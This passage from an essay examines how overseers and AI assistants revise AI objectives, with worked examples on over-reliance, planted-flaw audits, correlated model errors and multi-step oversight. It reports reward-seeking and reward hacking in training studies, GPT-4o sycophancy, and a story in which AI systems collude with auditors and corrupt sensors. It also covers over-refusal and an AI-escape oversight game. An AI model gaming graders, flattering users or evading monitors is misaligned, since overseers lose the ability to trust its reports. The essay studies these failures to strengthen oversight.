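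Participants also designed screens that would discourage regrading. Two of the four groups left out the choice to accept or reject each answer and provided only a button to finish the whole task. This makes sense for grading, where most answers need no attention, but it would be dangerous for amendments, because anything the overseer overlooked would take effect. An amendment should stay inactive until someone explicitly approves it. The study did not measure whether any of the designs helped people catch more errors.

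### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. That decision gives them something to compare the advice with. The experiment with the freelancers suggests that this is not a complete solution, because all of them gave their own estimates first and their confidence in wrong answers still rose. No group skipped this step, so over-reliance might have been even worse without it.

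An initial judgment is probably more useful if it is specific. For the medicine rule, an overseer could follow this order:

1. Read some of the original complaints, and write down how the chatbot should respond in ten cases. A colleague supplies some of the cases, so that the assistant does not control them all.
2. Read the draft, and see how a model that follows it responds in the same cases.
3. Read the test results and the strongest objections to the draft.
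4. Record a decision and the reason for it.
5. Read the assistant's recommendation, and record any change of mind.

In step 1, the overseer might decide that the chatbot should help a user who wants to eat less salt while taking blood pressure tablets. If the draft makes the model refuse, the overseer sees the conflict before reading any argument for the draft. At two minutes per case, this step takes 20 minutes.

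Steps 2 to 4 put the evidence before the verdict, as in the most successful version of the DeepMind experiment. The reasoning and verdict are still included, at the end, because they can help when the assistant is right. Jain and colleagues did not test this order, so a company that adopts it should check whether changes of mind in step 5 improve decisions. If those changes usually make decisions worse, the company should drop the recommendation.

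Some of the evidence also has to come from outside the assistant's summary, since the summary may omit the harm that matters. In the DeepMind experiment, raters could search the web themselves. An overseer needs similar access to the complaints and the tests.

### Measuring approval with bad drafts

Planted flaws can test overseers as well as AI tools. A company can mix in drafts it has deliberately damaged and count how many the overseers reject. Airport security services similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage.

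In this procedure, someone other than the assistant and the overseer takes a sound draft and introduces a flaw. For the medicine rule, they might limit it to blood pressure tablets, weaken "must not" to "should avoid", or add a ban that would stop ordinary advice about food. The overseer receives the flawed draft with the usual summary, and it looks like any other draft. After the overseer decides, the organizer reveals the flaw and withdraws the draft so it can't take effect. Overseers should know that some drafts are fake, but not which ones.

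Small samples give only a rough estimate of how often overseers catch damaged drafts. If they reject 16 of 20, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Narrowing the uncertainty to about 10 percentage points either way takes about 60 drafts. That is practical for rubric items, which arrive in large numbers, but a company that amends its main specification a few times a year would need to run separate exercises.

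The same method can directly measure how much people over-rely on AI when approving amendments, without inferring it from results on fact-checking or exam questions. The organizer randomly divides the damaged drafts into two groups and adds a recommendation to approve to every draft in one group. If overseers catch 80% of the drafts without a recommendation but 60% of those with one, the recommendation causes them to miss another 20% of the damaged drafts. Detecting a difference that large would take about 80 drafts in each group. Some sound drafts should carry a recommendation to reject, to show how often the assistant's advice stops a good amendment.

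Reviewers probably catch a larger share of the flaws planted in drafts than of real flaws, especially if the planted ones are crude. Amendments that people approved and later had to withdraw make more realistic tests, because at least one reviewer has already missed their flaws. OpenAI's addition of user ratings to GPT-4o's reward would be a good basis for one such test, with the details changed so that nobody recognizes it.

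## Whether the assistant becomes an incomplete proxy itself

An assistant that flags problems, writes summaries and drafts amendments needs an objective of its own. Its developers might train it to find planted flaws, to agree with expert labels or to win overseers' approval. All three are measurable, and none covers everything that people want from the assistant. This leads to the main objection to AI-assisted revision:

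1. Developers build the assistant to a standard they can measure.
2. That standard leaves out at least one attribute people care about, so the assistant does not report on it.
3. The overseer revises the objective according to what the assistant reports.
4. The optimizer takes resources from whatever the objective leaves out.
5. Repeated revision therefore protects the attributes that the assistant reports and moves the damage to those it does not.

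Steps 1 and 2 are hard to deny, because developers cannot train an assistant on something they cannot measure, and the assistant's objective is no easier to complete than the optimizer's. Step 3 is more doubtful, because overseers also hear from users, colleagues and journalists. The conclusion holds only to the extent that these sources stop influencing revisions.

### The recommender when nobody reports well-being

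Suppose the assistant measures the recommender's revenue, engagement and diversity accurately but never reports community well-being. The overseer judges success by the sum of the three reported attributes, and each revision directs the optimizer to raise that sum. The recommender again starts with revenue at 1, engagement and diversity at 5 each, and well-being at 7, so the reported sum is 11 and utility is 18. In the table, the reported sum rises by 1 a week. At first only revenue rises, and later all three reported attributes rise equally.

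| Week | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Reported sum | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 11 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6.40 | 13 | 19.40 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 3.83 | 16 | 19.83 |
| 6 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 5.67 | 1.91 | 17 | 18.91 |
| 6.3 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 5.77 | 0 | 17.32 | 17.32 |

For four weeks the reports are a good guide, because the reported sum and utility rise together. After that, the sum rises by another 2.32 while utility falls by 2.68 from the 20 it reached in week 4. Well-being loses its last 1.91 points in about two days. The overseer has seen only improvement, with the reported sum up 57%, but utility is now below its initial 18.

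If nobody had revised the revenue objective, utility would have ended at 10, so the assistant prevents most of the damage. It cannot prevent the rest by speeding up revisions, because every revision is meant to increase the same incomplete sum. Switching the objective between revenue, engagement and diversity would not help either. In the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, an efficient optimizer never raises an attribute outside its objective. Well-being can therefore only fall or stay the same until someone adds it to the objective.

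Their theorem about disastrous optimization concerns a single proxy that nobody changes, so it does not directly cover a loop with revisions. It seems to extend to such a loop under certain conditions, although this is an inference from the paper and not one of its results. The theorem treats the optimizer as a black box, and we can draw the box around the optimizer, the assistant and the overseer together. If all revisions depend only on a fixed set of reported attributes, and the three together maximize some fixed, continuous, increasing function of those attributes, the box behaves like a single optimizer with an incomplete proxy. The theorem then applies if its other conditions hold, including a low enough minimum for the neglected attribute.

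The inference fails if the overseer stops early or learns about well-being some other way. It can also fail if the overseer keeps changing what counts as success, so that the loop never maximizes any one function.

The evidence for this kind of fixed gap is mostly theoretical, but two earlier cases are similar. OpenAI's launch evaluations for GPT-4o did not track sycophancy, and the company released a model that scored well on them but flattered its users. In one long run where AI agents searched for ways to make a model safer, nearly all the attempts that the researchers' checks rejected had failed a test for excessive refusals. Without that test, the search would have selected a model that refused too much.

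### When everyone misses the same thing

An overseer who looks for problems independently will catch some that the assistant misses. The share of problems that both miss depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

| Share of the assistant's misses that the person also misses | Problems that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 30%, as when mistakes are independent | 6% |
| 60% | 12% |
| 100% | 20% |

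Out of 1,000 problems, the person and the assistant both miss 60 if their mistakes are independent, and 200 if the person misses everything that the assistant misses. Even 200 is fewer than the 300 that the person would miss alone. But if the assistant's reports persuade the person to stop looking, they miss all 200 problems that the assistant misses, no matter how many of those the person would have caught.

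In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, people's mistakes on the uncertain sentences overlapped only modestly with the AI's until they saw its reasoning and verdicts. An overseer can avoid much of the overlap by looking at the evidence before the AI's reasoning and verdicts.

Using several models seems like an obvious way to fill the remaining gaps, but models often make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this with a score that corrects for accuracy:

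$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often they would agree if their mistakes were independent. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 1.3%, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, the score is 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives each option.

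Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Mistakes were more alike in the more accurate groups. If this trend continues as models improve and overseers rely more on AI, a second model will provide a less independent check.

The same researchers had nine models judge whether other models' answers were correct, without giving them the correct answers. Each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like its own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for each judge after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers correct for a much smaller model in its own family and 67% for Llama-3.1-70B, although the small model scored lower than Llama on a multiple-choice version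 of the questions (41% versus 51%). An assistant that resembles the optimizer may fail to report the mistakes they share.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found the same pattern in larger collections of answers. In data on 71 models and about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models again agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. Sharing a developer was associated with only 2 percentage points more agreement in this data and 7 in another collection of 349 models. Buying the assistant from another company therefore probably removes only a small part of the overlap in errors.

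Adding many models may not help much either. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been independent, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview, but about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so shared error does not explain the whole difference. Still, an overseer who has 20 models review the same draft should not expect anything like 20 independent opinions.

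Most of these models are now old, but newer models still share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 science questions. All four models were wrong on six questions, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared were usually high-confidence. With as few as 12 shared errors to compare, the excess over chance was not statistically significant.

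The Colombian results also suggest that overseers would do better to investigate any problem that even one model reports than to act only on those that most models report. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, and requiring a majority would discard much of this knowledge. Investigating every report would, however, give people more false flags to check. These multiple-choice tests have known answers, and the overlap between models may be larger or smaller when they look for neglected attributes.

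### When training rewards approval

A gap in the assistant's coverage can grow if developers train it on overseers' approval. Overseers can easily confirm a report that revenue has fallen. A warning that a community is slowly deteriorating is harder to confirm, may delay a release and may turn out to be wrong, so overseers will probably approve of it less often.

Suppose 10% of the assistant's warnings concern well-being, and these earn an average reward of 0.3, while the others earn 0.8. Under the theory of training described earlier, training multiplies an output's frequency by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is its reward and $\beta$ measures how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If $\beta = 0.25$, the ratio of well-being warnings to other warnings is multiplied by $e^{-2}$, or about 0.14, so their share falls from 10% to 1.5%. This happens without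 anyone deciding to neglect well-being, and overseers will probably feel that the assistant has become more useful.

Some recent evidence suggests that training can make models more responsive to what they believe earns a reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one set, graders rewarded code written in a certain style, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred a different style. The other set reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the difference, in percentage points, between how often the two copies used the style:

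$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers it} - \text{rate when the authority prefers it}$$

A model that ignores both preferences has a gap of about zero, and one that always follows the grader has a gap of 100. The researchers measured this gap at several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. In similar tests without a grader, the model's preference for one authority over another stayed near zero. By late in training, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. One test of this made the model promise not to use a restricted tool, then gave it a task it could finish only by breaking the promise.

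To check the method, the researchers also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack rewards. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less for a second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5.

This study did not involve training an assistant to help with revisions, so we can only infer that one trained on approval would learn to report what overseers like to hear. The inference seems reasonable, because overseers would be grading the assistant. Such an assistant would be hard to detect by measuring approval, since its ratings would be high.

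Penalizing omissions may not solve the problem. *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), a talk by an AI alignment researcher, describes a system that receives a low reward after people discover its bad behaviour. The system might learn to behave well, or it might learn to prevent people from discovering the behaviour next time. Christiano considers it unclear which it would learn. Similarly, an assistant penalized for missing a harm could learn to look harder for harms, or to write reports that make its omissions harder to trace. Christiano also expects that if such problems are real, researchers will probably see clear experimental evidence before the problems become catastrophic.

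### A story about patching objectives

Christiano's earlier *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) imagines where AI-assisted revision could lead. In the story, AI systems run much of the economy and the military, and people no longer understand the systems' decisions well enough to judge them directly. People instead judge the results, such as the balance in an investment account or the safety of a city in a war game.

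The early failures in the story are easy to fix. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report false earnings, and drones let an enemy take a city as long as messages from the city look normal. People then amend the objectives. They penalize advisers for frauds that emerge later, audit the auditors, replace false figures with corrected ones, and check on the city by satellite.

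These patches work on the failures that people know about. But AI systems increasingly build the sensors, run the audits and explain the results, and people struggle to understand what any of these systems do. People also train AI watchdogs to warn them of danger. The warnings lead to real improvements at first, but later people cannot tell real warnings from bogus ones. Some AI auditors never find a problem, while more sceptical ones always find one but cannot demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Eventually, the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it, and people lose control or die.

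People can use their existing sensors to design better ones, but only to improve on a metric they can already measure. Extending the sensors to measure something new depends on a person recognizing a good idea, and in the story this step fails because it becomes "hopelessly slow" compared with the automated world. An assistant that speeds up diagnosing, drafting and testing would not remove that limit.

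Christiano's story differs from his forecast. He assumes that alignment is somewhat harder than he expects and that the outcome is worse, although society handles AI more competently. He places the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points. He says the story would be significantly less frightening if AI progress were much slower, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. He also leaves out the work that powerful assistants might do on alignment. In the story, AI systems corrupt the sensors. The objection to AI assistance does not require this, because the recommender can damage well-being without interfering with the assistant.

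### Compared with unaided people

People who revise objectives without AI also work from an incomplete list. They have less time to look, get tired of reading complaints and are more likely to overlook problems that only show up across thousands of cases. An incomplete assistant should therefore be judged by comparing a person who uses it with a person who has no assistant. In the examples above, the assistant reduces the problems the person misses from 300 to at most 200, and leaves the recommender's utility at 17.32 instead of 10.

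This reply is strong as long as the person keeps the sources of information they had before. Suppose an overseer without an assistant uses the recommender every day and stops it soon after it starts to feel worse, perhaps in week 5, when utility is still close to 20. With an assistant, the same overseer might see the reported sum rising, assume their own impression is wrong and let the optimizer continue until well-being is gone. The assistant does more harm than good here because its reports replace the overseer's own impression, which was vague but more complete.

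A company could test for this effect by planting problems that it knows the assistant misses and showing the assistant's reports to only some of the overseers. If those overseers catch fewer of the problems than the others do, the company should change how or when it shows the reports.

### Whether criticism is easier than production

A second reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. A reader can spot a flaw in an argument they could not have written, and a program can quickly verify a completed puzzle. An assistant might therefore find flaws in the work of an optimizer more capable than itself. Goel and colleagues mention promising results on tasks where solutions are easier to check than to produce.

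*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers some support from an experiment in which one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. Hiding a fault was difficult, and even the strongest attackers did not succeed significantly more than 50% of the time against the weakest reviewers. More capable attackers succeeded more often because more of their faults worked, but their working faults were no harder to spot.

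However, checking is easier than producing only when the checker knows what to check for. An assistant can add three numbers to confirm that the reported sum has risen. But it would have to search through everything people might care about to confirm that the sum omits nothing important. Writing a complete objective requires the same search, so a critic has no obvious advantage over the writer.

Critics are more useful when they can see outcomes. A person who would never have thought to list community well-being as an objective might still notice that something is wrong after visiting a group where nobody talks any more. This is an advantage of criticism over writing objectives in advance. But the outcome has to exist before anyone can criticize it, so some of the damage will already have happened.

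### Who revises the assistant, and how fast

Developers can also revise the assistant, whereas the objection assumes that its gaps are fixed. Once somebody notices that the assistant never reports well-being, developers can add well-being to its criteria. In the recommender example, the optimizer would then have an incentive to restore well-being, and utility could return to 20.

Revising the assistant is another revision loop with its own time limit. In the example, the company has to add well-being by week 4 to avoid any loss, and before about week 6.3 to keep utility above its initial level. If a company uses AI help to revise its objective every 19.5 days, as in the earlier example, but reviews the assistant's criteria only twice a year, it will make about nine revisions in a row with the same blind spot.

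A second assistant could help to revise the first, but somebody would then have to revise the second. Whether this regress matters depends on how much the assistants' blind spots overlap. If each new assistant misses 20% of the remaining gaps and its misses are independent, one assistant leaves 20% of the gaps, two leave 4% and three leave 0.8%. If all the assistants miss the same gaps, 20% remain however many are used. The studies of shared errors suggest that the share left is between these extremes, and probably well above the independent figures when the models are similar.

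The regress has to end with people, because they decide what counts as a harm. They can make this easier by stating broad criteria, such as "report any lasting change that users regret". A broad criterion needs revising less often than a list of metrics, but it is harder to measure, so developers may train the assistant on a narrower proxy. For well-being, they might count the complaints that contain the word "regret", which would again leave a gap between what is measured and what people care about.

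How fast AI objectives can be revised ultimately depends on how fast people can recognize that a new kind of harm matters. An assistant can help by showing them examples sooner, but it has no basis for selecting examples of a harm it does not recognize.

### Oversight in several steps

Some researchers hope to build up oversight gradually. In recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, people use AI assistants to help them evaluate a system that is too complex to judge unaided. They use those evaluations to train the system, which can then help them evaluate the next one. People would receive better help at each stage and might notice attributes that they would have missed with a weaker assistant. Related proposals use trusted models to oversee slightly stronger ones, which then oversee even stronger models.

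Engels and colleagues tried to measure how well this would work. They rated models with Elo scores, a system from chess in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an overseer with rating $E_G$ defeats an opponent with rating $E_H$. This chance is 50% when the ratings are equal and 9% when the opponent's rating is 400 points higher. Each model had a rating for general ability and a separate rating for each side of each game, because a generally strong model still plays some sides better than others.

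Oversight over several steps works only if every step succeeds. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more chances to fail. Suppose the system has 400 more points of general ability than the first overseer, each point of general ability is worth one point in the game, and the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage over equally able opponents. Overseeing the system in one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three equal steps, each succeeds 82% of the time, but all three succeed only 56% of the time. Two steps are best in this example, and adding more makes failure more likely.

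For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the researchers estimated these success rates with the best number of steps:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other players to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
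| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

The rates fall further for stronger systems. They do not predict how real oversight would perform, because the games are simple, the models are old and the opponent always tries to defeat the overseer, which an ordinary recommender does not do. The differences between games may be more useful than the rates. In most of the debate tests, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. The choice of task can therefore favour the overseer, and companies can measure this effect before they rely on a particular arrangement.

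None of the games tests for a neglected attribute. The hidden fault is either present or absent, and the overseer knows from the start what to look for. A 100% success rate would show that a series of AI overseers can enforce a stated criterion, but it would be little evidence that they would discover that the criterion leaves out well-being.

Similarity between the models could also limit what each step adds. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on weaker models' answers for 15 tasks. The stronger models improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy. Developers who build each overseer from the previous version of the same model may therefore gain less than they expect, and could pass a blind spot on to every later version.

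### Limiting the damage from a blind spot

An overseer can look for signs that a report omits something without knowing what it omits. In the recommender, the squares of the three reported attributes total 51 at the start and 100 at the end. Users' attention is limited, so the extra 49 must have come from attributes that weren't reported. Real systems have no such exact budget, but a team can often see that users spend as many hours on a service as before, and ask what they have stopped doing there. The answer may be harmless, since a system can also improve by wasting less, but the question is worth asking whenever every reported number improves at once.

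Someone should also have the authority to act on what users say directly, even when the assistant's reports look good. The company should reward the assistant for more than overseers' approval. It could, for example, reward warnings that prove correct months later, including unwelcome ones, although this would still miss harms that nobody ever confirms.

Stopping the optimizer before it reaches its maximum may be the most reliable protection, because it does not require anyone to identify the neglected attribute. The reported sum can rise by 6.32. An overseer who stops after two-thirds of that rise leaves utility at 19.99, almost the best possible, and stopping after 90% leaves it at 19.37, compared with the initial 18. Utility falls below 18 only in the last 1% of the rise. This assumes that the overseer can estimate the maximum and that the damage appears immediately. If well-being responded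 months late, or had a much lower floor, the overseer would need a larger margin.
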